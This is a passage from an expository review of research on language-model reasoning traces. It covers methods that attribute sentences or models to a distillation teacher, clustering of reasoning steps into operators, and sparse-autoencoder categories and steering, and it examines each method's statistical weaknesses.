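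The rule subtracts probabilities, so 0.05 against 0.001 gives a difference of only 0.049. That is below every value of β that Liu and colleagues tried, so with those values the rule can never attribute the sentence to the teacher. The same difference also means very different things at different probabilities. A model that averages 0.9 per token is about 10 times as likely to write a given 20-token sentence as one that averages 0.8. With averages of 0.3 and 0.2, the difference is still 0.1, but the first model is about 3,300 times as likely to write the sentence.

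Subtraction avoids one fault of a rule based on ratios, which would attribute to the teacher sentences that it would almost never write, as long as the student was even less likely to write them. But the existing subtraction rule has a similar fault in the Boosted class. Liu and colleagues describe Boosted Sentences as behaviour that both models already had and that distillation made more likely. The rule requires only that the teacher and student give a sentence similar probabilities, so a sentence that is very unlikely under both also qualifies. If the distilled model makes an arithmetic mistake that neither the teacher nor the original student would make, the mistake will probably be classed as a Boosted Sentence.

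The two cases in which distillation left the probability at 0.50 have a different cause. Once a sentence fails the test for Shared, its label depends only on the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities, not on the distilled model's. When the teacher's probability is 0.62 and the student's is 0.50, the gap is too large for Shared and too small for Teacher, so the sentence is labelled Boosted by default. This can't happen to a sentence with an unchanged probability when β is 0.1, because α and β are then equal, but half of the published analyses use a higher β. Such cases are probably uncommon, since a model usually gives its own sentences a high probability. Requiring the distilled model's probability to be clearly above the student's for both Teacher and Boosted Sentences would exclude them.

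Averaging over a long sentence can also hide a disagreement about a single word. Suppose the teacher gives the first word of a 40-token sentence a probability of 0.5, and the student gives it 0.01. If both give each of the other 39 tokens 0.95, their geometric averages are 0.93 and 0.85. If the distilled model matches the teacher, the sentence is classified as Shared, even though the student would rarely have started it that way.

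### Where the four classes occur

Liu and colleagues plotted the classes by sentence position. At position three, for example, they took the third sentence of every response to a test and computed the share in each class. Responses differ in length, so fewer of them contribute to later positions, and the curves are most reliable near the start.

Teacher Sentences were especially common early on, partly for the trivial reason that the student never learned to produce the marker that opens a reasoning trace and so gives it a low probability. This may also affect the next few sentences, but the effect seems brief, because Boosted Sentences became much more frequent within a few steps. Liu and colleagues also observed that many early sentences analyse the question and plan what to do, and they suggest that starting this way may be typical of the teacher.

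Averaged over positions, Teacher and Boosted Sentences together made up more than 70% of sentences. Liu and colleagues conclude that distillation passes on the teacher's patterns and activates patterns the student already had. The combined figure is less sensitive to β than either share alone. Raising β moves sentences from the Teacher and Student classes into Boosted and does not change Shared, so it can raise the total for Teacher and Boosted but not lower it.

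However, some of the Boosted Sentences may have nothing to do with activation. Sampling alone makes a model give its own text a higher probability, on average, than any other model does. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this tends to make the distilled model's probability the highest of the three. To measure the effect, a researcher could distil the same student from the same teacher a second time and use the new model to score the first one's traces. The second model would have had equivalent training but wouldn't have generated the traces. If many Boosted Sentences became Shared when the second model's probabilities replaced the first's, sampling would explain a good part of the class.

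After about 4,000 tokens, the output of DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B quickly turned into Teacher Sentences. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can use only about 4,000 tokens of context effectively. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* that they trained it with a context length of 4K. On this account, the student had no learned behavior of its own for longer texts, so the distilled model had to rely on what it learned from the teacher. The other two models, whose students can handle much longer contexts, did not show this shift.

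Alternatively, the student may give poor probabilities to any text beyond the length it was trained on, even sentences it would readily have written near the beginning. It would then give a routine line such as "So 3 + 4 = 7" a low probability while the teacher gave it a high one, and the rule would label the line a Teacher Sentence. Both explanations predict the same curve. One could test them by showing the student only the question and the most recent 3,000 tokens or so. If the routine lines became Shared again, the shift would mostly reflect the student's failure on long texts, and the finding would be much less interesting.

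This matters for more than one curve, because responses to competition problems often run well past 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues chose β = 0.15 for this model on AIME partly because Teacher Sentences clearly predominated in most traces at that value. Many of those Teacher Sentences may come from the part of the trace where the student's probabilities are least reliable.

They also compared the teacher and the distilled model directly, using models they had trained. The gap between the two models' probabilities was small on the training traces and slightly larger on traces that the teacher wrote for test questions. The gap was smallest on the distilled model's own test traces when they used their preferred method of selecting training data. This is better evidence that the distilled model keeps to its teacher's patterns on new questions, because the comparison doesn't involve the student.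 But the distilled model's own text may just be easier to predict, which would narrow the gap for any pair of competent models.

All of this assumes that the test questions are new to the distilled model. If some were in its training data, it might be repeating the teacher's solutions from memory, and the Teacher Sentences would not be evidence of how it behaves in new situations. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, developed a way to check. They found that a distilled model gives most tokens a probability close to 1 when it answers a question it was trained on, and produces more low-probability tokens when the question is new. Their score measures how far the probabilities of the first tokens in a response fall below a high reference value. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the score ranked a random training question and a random new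 question in the right order 91.8% of the time. The method requires only the distilled model's probabilities, so it could screen test questions before provenance tracing, though it can't identify the teacher.

### The wrong-teacher control

A sceptic might suspect that Teacher Sentences are simply sentences that a strong reasoning model finds more likely than a weak model does. In that case any strong model could take the teacher's place. The control with gpt-oss-120b in place of DeepSeek-R1, which made Teacher Sentences the rarest class, counts against this. Liu and colleagues ran it on a version of Qwen3-4B-Base that they had trained on R1's solutions to mathematics questions. (The captions of the relevant figures name DeepSeek's two distilled models, but the text describes this one.)

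However, the control tried only one wrong candidate, and later work suggests that gpt-oss-120b was an unfortunate choice.

That evidence comes from Rawat, Chen and colleagues' *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026). They fine-tuned small models, each on responses from one of three teachers, and kept the 19 that improved. Among other methods, they scored each distilled model's text under four candidate teachers, the same direction of scoring as in provenance tracing, and chose the candidate that gave the text the highest likelihood. This identified the teacher for all seven models taught by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, two of the six taught by Qwen3-8B, and none of the six taught by GPT-OSS-120B. Overall, it was correct for 47% of the models, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

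GPT-OSS-120B did not stand out even on text from models it had taught. Its low share of Teacher Sentences in the control might therefore reflect how it scores other models' writing in general. Comparing its probabilities with the student's would not remove such a bias, because the student's probabilities are the same whichever candidate is treated as the teacher. But Rawat and colleagues trained each model on only about 1,000 responses, while Liu and colleagues drew on 50,000 questions, so the smaller training sets may have left weaker traces of the teacher.

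The natural follow-up would be to reverse the roles with the model that Liu and colleagues distilled from gpt-oss-120b for another experiment, using gpt-oss-120b as the right teacher and R1 as the wrong one. An even harder test would keep R1 as the right teacher and use a wrong teacher that writes more like it, such as QwQ-32B.

For models with several teachers, such as LIMO-v2, they instead measured how much more frequent Teacher Sentences were in correct answers than in incorrect ones, and summed the difference over the first 400 positions. On GPQA-Diamond, the sum was 9.41 with R1 as the teacher and 7.66 with QwQ-32B. On AIME, it was 7.09 with R1 and 7.88 with QwQ-32B. They tentatively suggest that R1's examples were particularly helpful for science. But the GPQA-Diamond sums average 2.4 and 1.9 percentage points per position, and without a measure of uncertainty, it's hard to tell whether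 that difference is meaningful.

### Other ways to find a model's teacher

Earlier work had found that the probability a teacher gives a text doesn't reliably show whether its student wrote it. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) distilled each of five teachers into GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on tasks such as summarising news and answering questions. Contrary to their expectation, a teacher often didn't give its own student's text the highest probability. Gemma, for example, gave its own student's summaries much lower probability than those of some other models' students. Grammar was more useful than probability when they replaced words with their parts of speech and trained a classifier on the most common four-word patterns in the teachers' text. The classifier identified the right teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with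 20% for guessing.

Rawat and colleagues got much better results by reversing the comparison. Each candidate teacher answers a set of questions. Its score is the average log-probability per token of its answers under the distilled model, minus the average under an earlier version of that model, ideally the student. The candidate with the highest score is the likely teacher.

This design avoids several of the problems with provenance tracing. If a candidate's text is easy for any model to predict, both versions give it a high probability and the advantage cancels out. The two versions usually share a vocabulary, so they divide the text into the same tokens. Subtracting the logarithms of two probabilities compares them by ratio, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.05 counts for more than a rise from 0.44 to 0.82. The method identified the teacher of all 19 models trained for the study. From ten candidates,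 it also identified R1 as the teacher of seven publicly released models, six of them DeepSeek's own. In one series of tests, 32 training examples were enough to rank the right teacher first.

This method also has weaknesses. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, accuracy on the released models fell from 100% to zero. Accuracy can also depend heavily on which model is used as the student's earlier version. For GPT-OSS-120B's students that started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the base version of that model instead, which hasn't learned to follow instructions, reduced accuracy from 100% to zero. It is also harder to tell whether the teacher is among the candidates. A cut-off that gave the right verdict in 85.5% of the controlled cases was right in only 53.6% of cases with released models, although recalibrating it on other models distilled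 from R1 raised the latter figure to 92.9%.

Developers often continue to train a model after distillation, which could obscure which model it was distilled from. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, studied this with twelve public models that other groups had built on two of DeepSeek's distilled models. Their method uses only text. It profiles each candidate teacher by its sequences of three to five parts of speech and discards patterns that all the candidates use at similar rates. It then tests whether the model is closer to one candidate than expected from the candidates' usual distances from each other. The method traced all twelve models to R1 on each of four sets of questions, two mathematical and two conversational.

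Jang and colleagues also ran the method of Rawat and colleagues on the same models. With the original student as the earlier version, the method traced all twelve to R1 on the mathematical questions, but at most four on either conversational set. With an already distilled model as the earlier version, it traced only three of the twelve on the mathematical questions. Provenance tracing could fail in the same way. If the supposed student had already learned from the teacher, all three models would give similar probabilities to many of the sentences that reflect what it had learned, and those sentences would be classed as Shared.

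The other methods identify a teacher for a whole model or response, and only provenance tracing classifies individual sentences. It also requires the most access:

| Method | Text it examines | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance tracing | The distilled model's | Token probabilities from the teacher, the student and the distilled model |
| Rawat and colleagues | The candidate teachers' | Full traces from the candidates, and token probabilities from the distilled model and an earlier version |
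| Wadhwa and colleagues | Both | Text only |
| Jang and colleagues | Both | Text only |

Access to the teacher is usually the main obstacle to provenance tracing. A researcher needs the probability the teacher assigns to every token of a text that another model wrote, which in practice means running the teacher from its published weights. This is possible for R1, though the model has 671 billion parameters and Rawat and colleagues needed eight H200 graphics processors to run it. Provenance tracing isn't possible when the teacher is a closed commercial model that returns only text, even if the distilled model's developers disclose which teacher they used.

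## Discovering categories first and naming them afterwards

Provenance tracing doesn't need a list of behaviours, but its labels don't describe what a sentence does. Fixed schemes do, but only in terms that someone thought of in advance. Several research teams have tried to avoid both problems by having a program cluster similar pieces of many traces before a person or a language model names the clusters. The program can compare the pieces by their wording or by the hidden states of the model that wrote them.

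### Seven operators from three opening words

*ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) analyses only the wording of reasoning traces, so it could include any model that shows its full trace, even if the model's weights are not public. Its dataset contains 44,662 traces from 12 models, including versions of Claude, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1, on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning.

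They start from the first three words of each sentence, such as "wait let me" or "so the answer", which they call a pivot. Single words are too ambiguous for this purpose, because "but" and "so" can open almost any kind of sentence, while longer phrases rarely recur. A pivot has to pass three filters:

1. It occurs in at least 100 traces.
2. It occurs in traces from at least three of the benchmarks.
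3. All three of its words are among the 2,000 most frequent in the corpus.

The second and third filters remove phrases about a particular subject, such as "the double bond" in chemistry, which leaves 5,464 pivots. Each pivot opens a span that runs until the next sentence with an accepted pivot, so a sentence with an unusual opening takes the same label as the sentence before it.

The sentence encoder e5-small then turns each pivot into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. K-means clustering divides the embeddings into K groups. It starts with K centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

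Researchers have to choose K, the number of groups. Lee, Queen and Zou tried every value from 6 to 11. For each value, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort held-out spans into the resulting groups and measured its agreement with the clustering using Cohen's kappa. Agreement was highest with seven groups, at 0.693, compared with 0.648 for nine. If they used about 50 spans per group, as in a later test, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

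| Reasoning operator | Typical openings | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | let me think, let me check | Starts a new operation |
| Grounding | I need to, the question is | Refers to facts or given information |
| Constraining | we need to, now we need | States a necessary condition |
| Inferring | so the answer, thus final answer | Draws a conclusion |
| Qualifying | hmm, but the problem | Adds a caveat or complication |
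| Hypothesizing | alternatively perhaps, for example if | Considers a tentative possibility |
| Backtracking | wait no, wait let me | Signals a possible error |

They call the first four operators committal and the other three reflective. Labelling a new trace only requires looking up its pivots in a table, so a computer can label the whole corpus in under two minutes.

As a test of whether the names fit, three language models sorted 350 held-out spans by operator, using each operator's name, description and 12 typical openings. They chose the right operator for 70% to 76% of the spans, compared with 14% expected from guessing. However, each span begins with the words that determined its operator, so a model could get many right by matching phrases. The result shows that the names suit the openings, but not that the spans do what the names suggest.

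A sentence's opening words can mislead a reader about its category. "Let me check" and "let me verify" belong to Initiating along with "let me think", although a reader would call the first two checking. In a sample trace about the integer roots of a polynomial, one sentence starting with "Therefore" lists the possible roots and is labelled Hypothesizing, and another gives the final answer and is labelled Qualifying, though most readers would call both conclusions.

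The name "backtracking" also overstates what usually happens in those spans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,294 passages that began with this operator, all from GPQA traces. In 85.4% of them, the model that wrote the trace was rechecking a single calculation or fact. It gave up its overall strategy in only 1.6%.

### Comparing answers to the same problem

Lee, Queen and Zou then used the operators to predict whether an answer is right. They measured success with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two correct traces score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct trace scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

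A predictor can get a high AUC just by recognising easy problems. Suppose models attempt an easy problem and a hard one ten times each, and get nine attempts right on the easy problem and one on the hard one. A predictor that gives every trace for the easy problem the same high score and every trace for the hard one the same low score has an AUC of 0.90 across all 20 traces. Within each problem, though, all the scores are tied, so the AUC is 0.5, which shows that the predictor can't distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones. Lee, Queen and Zou therefore compute the AUC separately for each problem and average the results.

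They did this on six of the benchmarks, with 33,209 traces. One predictor combines 117 statistics about the operators, such as how often one follows another, with word frequencies from the start of each span. The other is a small transformer that takes only the sequence of operator labels as input.

| What the predictor uses | Six benchmarks | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 0.507 | 0.500 |
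| Share of Backtracking spans | 0.594 | 0.621 |
| Number of spans opening with "wait" | 0.600 | 0.679 |
| The model's own verdict on its trace | 0.512 | 0.501 |
| Operator statistics and opening words | 0.701 | 0.779 |
| Sequence of operators only | 0.701 | 0.801 |

A predictor given only the sequence of operators does as well as one that also has the words, so the seven labels seem to keep most of the information about correctness in the openings. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) also predicted correctness from structure without wording. It used a fixed set of links between steps and reached 65% to 71% accuracy on GPQA.

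Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty but not for differences between models. Each problem's traces come from all 12 models, and some models are right more often than others, so a predictor could do well by recognising the stronger models' traces.

A classifier that used both the operators and the opening words identified which of the 12 models had written a trace 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. Its AUC for separating one model's traces from all the others' averaged 0.987. It most often confused two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. This suggests that their opening words depend more on the teacher they share than on their base models.

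The predictions from partial traces add to this suspicion. Across the six benchmarks, the sequence of operators gave an AUC of 0.664 after half of a trace and 0.605 after only a tenth. A tenth of a trace contains little reasoning to assess, but it may be enough to recognise the model's style. Lee, Queen and Zou acknowledge that the operator frequencies partly reflect individual models. They have up to five attempts by each model at each problem, so they could check how much this matters by comparing only attempts by the same model.

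The grading may add some noise too. The sample trace about integer roots correctly concludes that they are 1 and −2, but its table marks it as incorrect. If this is a grading error and not a slip in the table, similar errors could matter on MATH-500, the benchmark of competition problems where the sequence predictor did worst (0.612). Only about 5% of the traces there are marked wrong.

### Committal and reflective operators on hard problems

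Reflective operators were more common in incorrect traces overall, but this depended on the problem's difficulty. Lee, Queen and Zou called a problem easy if more than two-thirds of the models solved it and hard if fewer than a third did. They computed the committal–reflective gap, the share of committal operators in a trace minus the share of reflective ones.

| | Gap in correct traces | Gap in incorrect traces | AUC of the gap |
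|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 44.2 points | 7.5 points | 0.76 |
| Hard problems | 30.4 points | 34.9 points | 0.48 |

On easy problems, a trace full of hedging and second thoughts is more likely to be wrong, but on hard problems these features don't indicate whether it is correct. Late in the traces for hard problems, correct traces had relatively more Hypothesizing and incorrect ones had relatively more Inferring. Lee, Queen and Zou suggest that reflection harms performance on easy problems and may help on hard ones.

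The first half of that suggestion may reverse cause and effect. A model may hedge on an easy problem because its reasoning has already gone wrong, which would make the hedging a symptom of the failure. Only an intervention could distinguish the two explanations. Chen and colleagues raised accuracy by steering models away from reflection, but they did not split their results by how many models could solve each problem.

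### Categories from hidden states

The opening words of a sentence are a crude guide to its content, since most of it comes later. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) instead grouped whole sentences by the model's hidden states. They collected traces for 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects, and split them into 430,122 sentences. For each sentence, they averaged the hidden states of its tokens at one layer.

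They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses each average and tries to rebuild it. For an average x, it computes:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Multiplying by W_enc gives each of the network's features a score. TopK keeps the three highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has a direction in the space of hidden states, stored as a column of W_dec. The network rebuilds the average by adding the directions of the three chosen features, weighted by their scores. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂.

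Autoencoders for language models usually have tens of thousands of features, but Venhoff and colleagues allowed between 5 and 50. With so few, the network can rebuild the averages well only if each feature covers a common kind of sentence. Each sentence's category is the feature with the highest score for that sentence.

This procedure does not require the categories to be kinds of reasoning. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the categories included arithmetic, statements of known equations and declarations of the answer, but also legal findings, presumably because MMLU-Pro contains law questions.

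OpenAI's o4-mini read 100 of each category's highest-scoring sentences and 100 random ones, then named the category. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the names and descriptions picked out the right sentences, how well individual sentences fitted them, and how distinct the categories were. Venhoff and colleagues used the average of these scores to choose the layer and the number of categories. Good settings had between 10 and 20 categories.

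They also trained one autoencoder with 15 features five times from different random starting points. On average, 93% of the features in one run matched a feature in another with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. These matches are good evidence that the categories are stable only if features within the same autoencoder differ from each other, but an appendix puts the similarity between those features near 1.0. If that is true, almost any feature would match any other. The appendix may be misworded, because even the best matches between runs averaged only 0.886.

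### Steering a base model with the categories

Venhoff and colleagues used the categories to ask whether training for reasoning gives a model new abilities or teaches it when to use those it already has. They built a hybrid in which a base model, without this training, writes the text while a reasoning model processes the same text. For each category, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's hidden state, makes that model more likely to write what the reasoning model would write in a sentence of that category.

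Where the two models disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's hidden state determines the category, and the program adds that category's vector to the base model's hidden state. The outcome is the share of the gap in accuracy that the hybrid closes:

(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For example, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored 69.5% on grade-school problems, and the reasoning model trained from it by reinforcement learning scored 97.2%. The hybrid scored 95.5%, closing about 94% of the gap, although the program steered only 11.5% of the tokens.

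Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, but about 8% for the four distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use what it can already do, whereas distillation also changes how it does those things. They acknowledge that their method of finding the vectors may simply work less well for distilled models.

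These figures come from the paper's 2026 revision, whose conclusion about distillation differs from that of the first version. In the 2025 version, the hybrid for a distilled model with 32 billion parameters appeared to close 81.8% of the gap on grade-school problems. In the revision, the figure is 31.8%. The base model scored 92.6% in the first version, only 2.2 points below the distilled model, so a few answers could greatly change the share of the gap closed.

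In a control experiment, the program applied the vector of a randomly chosen category. For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method. The categories must therefore capture differences that matter for what the model should write next.

The control doesn't show that discovered categories are better than ones people could have listed. Venhoff and colleagues expect that a hand-made taxonomy would probably work about as well. They could test this by training vectors for the eight episodes that Li and colleagues adapted from Schoenfeld and comparing the resulting hybrid with their own.

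### RISE and the direction of confidence

A second method based on sparse autoencoders, RISE, uses many more features. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split the traces of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model at line breaks and used the hidden state at each break to represent a step. They then trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on steps from 500 mathematics problems.

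GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection, backtracking or other, and Zhang and colleagues looked up which features were most active for each label instead of naming all the features. The features for reflection and backtracking formed fairly compact groups that partly overlapped, while those for other steps were more scattered. Although the autoencoder found its features without labels, people had listed the two behaviours beforehand.

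Zhang and colleagues tested these features by averaging the ones specific to reflection into one vector, then weakening or strengthening that component of the hidden state at the end of every step. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the average number of reflections per trace was 90.5 without the intervention and ranged from 58.6 to 166.9 with it, depending on the strength. Intervening with this vector also changed the amount of reflection on GPQA-Diamond and a test of everyday logic.

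However, Zhang and colleagues applied the vector at the model's final layer, whose output only determines the probabilities of the next token. At the end of a step, that token is the first one of the next step, so the vector may simply change how likely the model is to start a step with a word like "Wait". Liu and colleagues did much the same when they blocked that word directly. The vector can therefore lengthen or shorten a trace without affecting whatever led the model to consider a check.

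RISE comes closer to discovering a category in its experiment on confidence. Zhang and colleagues searched for combinations of features that would lower the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one token has a probability of 1 and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The search needed no labels and no examples of confident text. The features it found reduced the average number of reflections on the 2025 AIME from 90.5 to 33.8 and the number of changes of approach from 35.5 to 5.9. At the start of steps, calculations largely replaced "Wait" and "Alternatively". The model solved six of the 30 problems instead of seven, which is too small a difference to show whether accuracy suffered.

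This direction is model-centric in origin because Zhang and colleagues defined it by the model's own probabilities and called it confidence afterwards. But they chose to look for entropy because earlier studies had linked it to performance.

### Where human meaning comes back in

In ReasonOps, the encoder introduces human meaning. Encoders like e5-small learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, so the distances between pivots already reflect how people use those phrases. The filters also favour general expressions over subject-specific ones and keep only pivots that occur in several benchmarks. This removes much of the vocabulary that isn't common, and each operator covers hundreds of phrases, so it would be surprising if one were missing from any model or benchmark. The presence of all seven operators in every model and benchmark is therefore weak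 evidence that extended reasoning has a common vocabulary, though Lee, Queen and Zou treat it as a sign of one.

Using hidden states avoids the outside encoder, but a language model still helps choose the number of categories, as it does in ReasonOps. This favours categories that are easy to describe. A grouping that closely followed the studied model's computation but was hard to put into words would get a low score, and the researchers would reject it.

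A number chosen this way can look like independent evidence in later work. *Step-Tagging* (2025) had a model suggest labels for steps without a fixed list, then merged them by hand into 13 or 14 types. It cites the finding by Venhoff and colleagues that 10 to 20 categories are enough, but that range also depends on what a language model can put into words.

A plausible name is weak evidence that a category exists, because a language model will find a fairly consistent theme even in spans that don't form a real group. Lee, Queen and Zou asked a model to name each cluster 30 times, with different example spans each time, and compared the descriptions. The median similarity was 0.660 for descriptions of the same cluster and 0.467 for descriptions of different clusters. When they gave the model random mixtures of spans, the similarity between descriptions of the same mixture was 0.565.

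The instructions can also determine what kind of name a category gets. Venhoff and colleagues had a person name 15 categories without seeing the model's names. Eight of the names matched, six matched partly and one did not. Where they differed, the person tended to describe the subject matter and the model the type of reasoning. For instance, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" where the model wrote "Applying Known Formulas". The model's prompt had asked for the cognitive function of the sentences, so it had to name a function. Both names may fit the sentences equally well.

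Other methods leave the naming to a person or make it part of the discovery. In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), the researchers clustered embeddings of steps and then read each cluster to summarise its role. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) has a language model compare traces from two models and describe how they differ. These descriptions could be used to identify which model produced a trace with 80% to 100% accuracy when the models differed in size, family or speciality. However, the method can only find differences that the comparing model can express.

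Researchers can even choose the human meaning first and then look for features that match it. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from ten words they associated with reasoning, such as "maybe" and "wait". They ranked an autoencoder's 65,536 features by how active they were around these words, read examples for the top 200 and kept 46.

A feature chosen this way might respond only to the words used in reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary text, which activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the setting. In Galichin and colleagues' autoencoder, the share was 77% with one set of reasoning texts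 and 59% with another. Ma, Liang and colleagues examined 248 of the remaining features more closely and found none that reliably tracked reasoning. For each one, a language model could write ordinary text that activated it, or reword the reasoning so that the feature was no longer active.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to the pressure to use few features. A word like "wait" is represented in much the same way inside the model each time, so one feature can capture it, whereas checking a result takes many forms and would need many features. Their results concern single features from large autoencoders that work token by token. A small autoencoder that works on sentence averages may be less sensitive to single words, but confirming this would require rewording the sentences in each category and checking whether they stay there.

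Much of the quantitative evidence doesn't depend on the operators' names. The transformer that predicts correctness receives the operators as numbers from 0 to 6, so renaming them wouldn't change its predictions. The evidence does depend on how the pivots are grouped, which Lee, Queen and Zou could test by randomly dividing the same 5,464 pivots into seven groups and retraining the predictor. If random groups did nearly as well, the similar meanings within each operator would have little to do with the predictor's success.

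## Whether teacher-like sentences explain higher scores

In provenance tracing, a program assigns classes from probabilities alone, without using information about which answers were correct. Liu and colleagues present the method as a decomposition that ties a model's output directly to its test performance, but they made that connection in a later step, when they divided the responses into correct and incorrect ones and compared how often each class occurred. They then trained new models on responses with many Teacher Sentences to see whether scores would rise.

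### Correct and incorrect answers

The researchers made the comparison separately at each sentence position. In DeepSeek's two distilled models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Teacher Sentences were generally more common in correct responses on both AIME and GPQA-Diamond. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026), a report on the model DASD-4B-Thinking, describes the same pattern in the 8-billion-parameter model and in one its developers had trained. Liu and colleagues find this intuitive because the teacher scores higher on these tests, so a distilled model that writes like the teacher should be right more often.

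The pattern was weaker in the larger LIMO-v2. Its correct responses had more Teacher Sentences early on, but the difference disappeared later and averaged only about two percentage points over the first 400 positions. LIMO-v2's training set was very small, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether a large model trained on more data would show a stronger link.

Boosted Sentences were more common in the incorrect responses of the two smaller models, but in the later parts of LIMO-v2's traces they were more common when the response was correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that not all of the student's existing habits are worth activating. They note that LIMO's developers got poor results when they trained 7-billion-parameter models the same way.

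The classification rule may offer a simpler explanation for the smaller models. Mistakes that only the distilled model would make tend to count as Boosted Sentences, so incorrect responses would contain more Boosted Sentences even if distillation had activated nothing. A larger model presumably makes fewer such mistakes, which could also help explain why LIMO-v2 differs. Counting only Boosted Sentences to which the teacher and student both assign fairly high probability would show how much of the link with errors remains.

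### Difficulty, length and position

Correct responses come mostly from easy questions and incorrect ones mostly from hard questions. Liu and colleagues pooled the responses to all questions, so a difference in how a model writes on easy and hard questions could look like a difference between correct and incorrect responses.

Correct responses can have a higher average share of Teacher Sentences than incorrect ones simply because responses to easier questions contain more of them. Suppose a model gets an easy question right in 14 of 16 attempts and a hard one right in 2 of 16. Teacher Sentences make up 60% of every response to the easy question and 50% of every response to the hard one, whether the answer is right or wrong. The average share is then 58.75% in correct responses and 51.25% in incorrect ones, a gap of 7.5 points. With the same success rates, a difference of only 2.7 points between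 the two questions would produce a gap of 2 points, about the size of LIMO-v2's. Comparing attempts at the same question, as Lee, Queen and Zou did with their operators, would remove this problem. Liu and colleagues could do this with their existing data, since they sampled several responses to each question.

Response length also complicates the comparison. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation* compares the classes by position partly because correct answers typically have fewer sentences. This prevents long responses from dominating the totals, but correct and incorrect responses still differ at any given position. Sentence 100 may be near the conclusion of a short correct response but in the middle of a long incorrect one. By sentence 300, many of the short responses have ended, and the remaining correct responses probably come from harder questions than those that ended earlier.

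The 7-billion-parameter model's output quickly turns into Teacher Sentences after about 4,000 tokens. If its correct responses had longer sentences than its incorrect ones, they would reach that point at an earlier sentence and appear more teacher-like even if their reasoning were no better.

Errors could also reduce the number of Teacher Sentences. After the distilled model makes a mistake, a strong teacher may assign a low probability to a sentence that continues without correcting it. Such errors can't explain a gap in the first few sentences, before the model has calculated anything, so the early gap is the more interesting evidence.

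### Training on responses with more Teacher Sentences

An experiment can avoid these problems by changing the number of Teacher Sentences in the training data and measuring the effect on scores. Liu and colleagues used datasets with several responses to each question from the same teacher. For each question, they chose the response with the most Teacher Sentences, a method they call teacher-guided data selection. They identified these sentences using only the gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities.

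They compared this with choosing a response at random and with GRAPE, a method that Dylan Zhang, Qirun Dai and Hao Peng proposed in 2025. It chooses the response to which the student already assigns the highest probability. All three methods produced training sets with the same number of responses. The table gives average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and two larger sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

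| Teacher | Student | Random | GRAPE | Most Teacher Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 60.9% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 74.0% | 74.6% | 76.4% |

Teacher-guided selection beat random choice by 1.7 to 2.5 points in all four settings, while GRAPE did worse than random in two. The consistency is encouraging, but much of the gain comes from the two AIME tests, which make up half of each average but have only 30 questions each. In the first setting, accuracy rose by 4.9 and 4.6 points on the AIME tests, fell by 0.4 on MATH-500 and rose by 0.7 on OlympiadBench. On 30 questions, 4.9 points is about one and a half more correct answers. Liu and colleagues give one score for each combination of method and test, so it isn't clear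 how much the results would change if they trained the models again.

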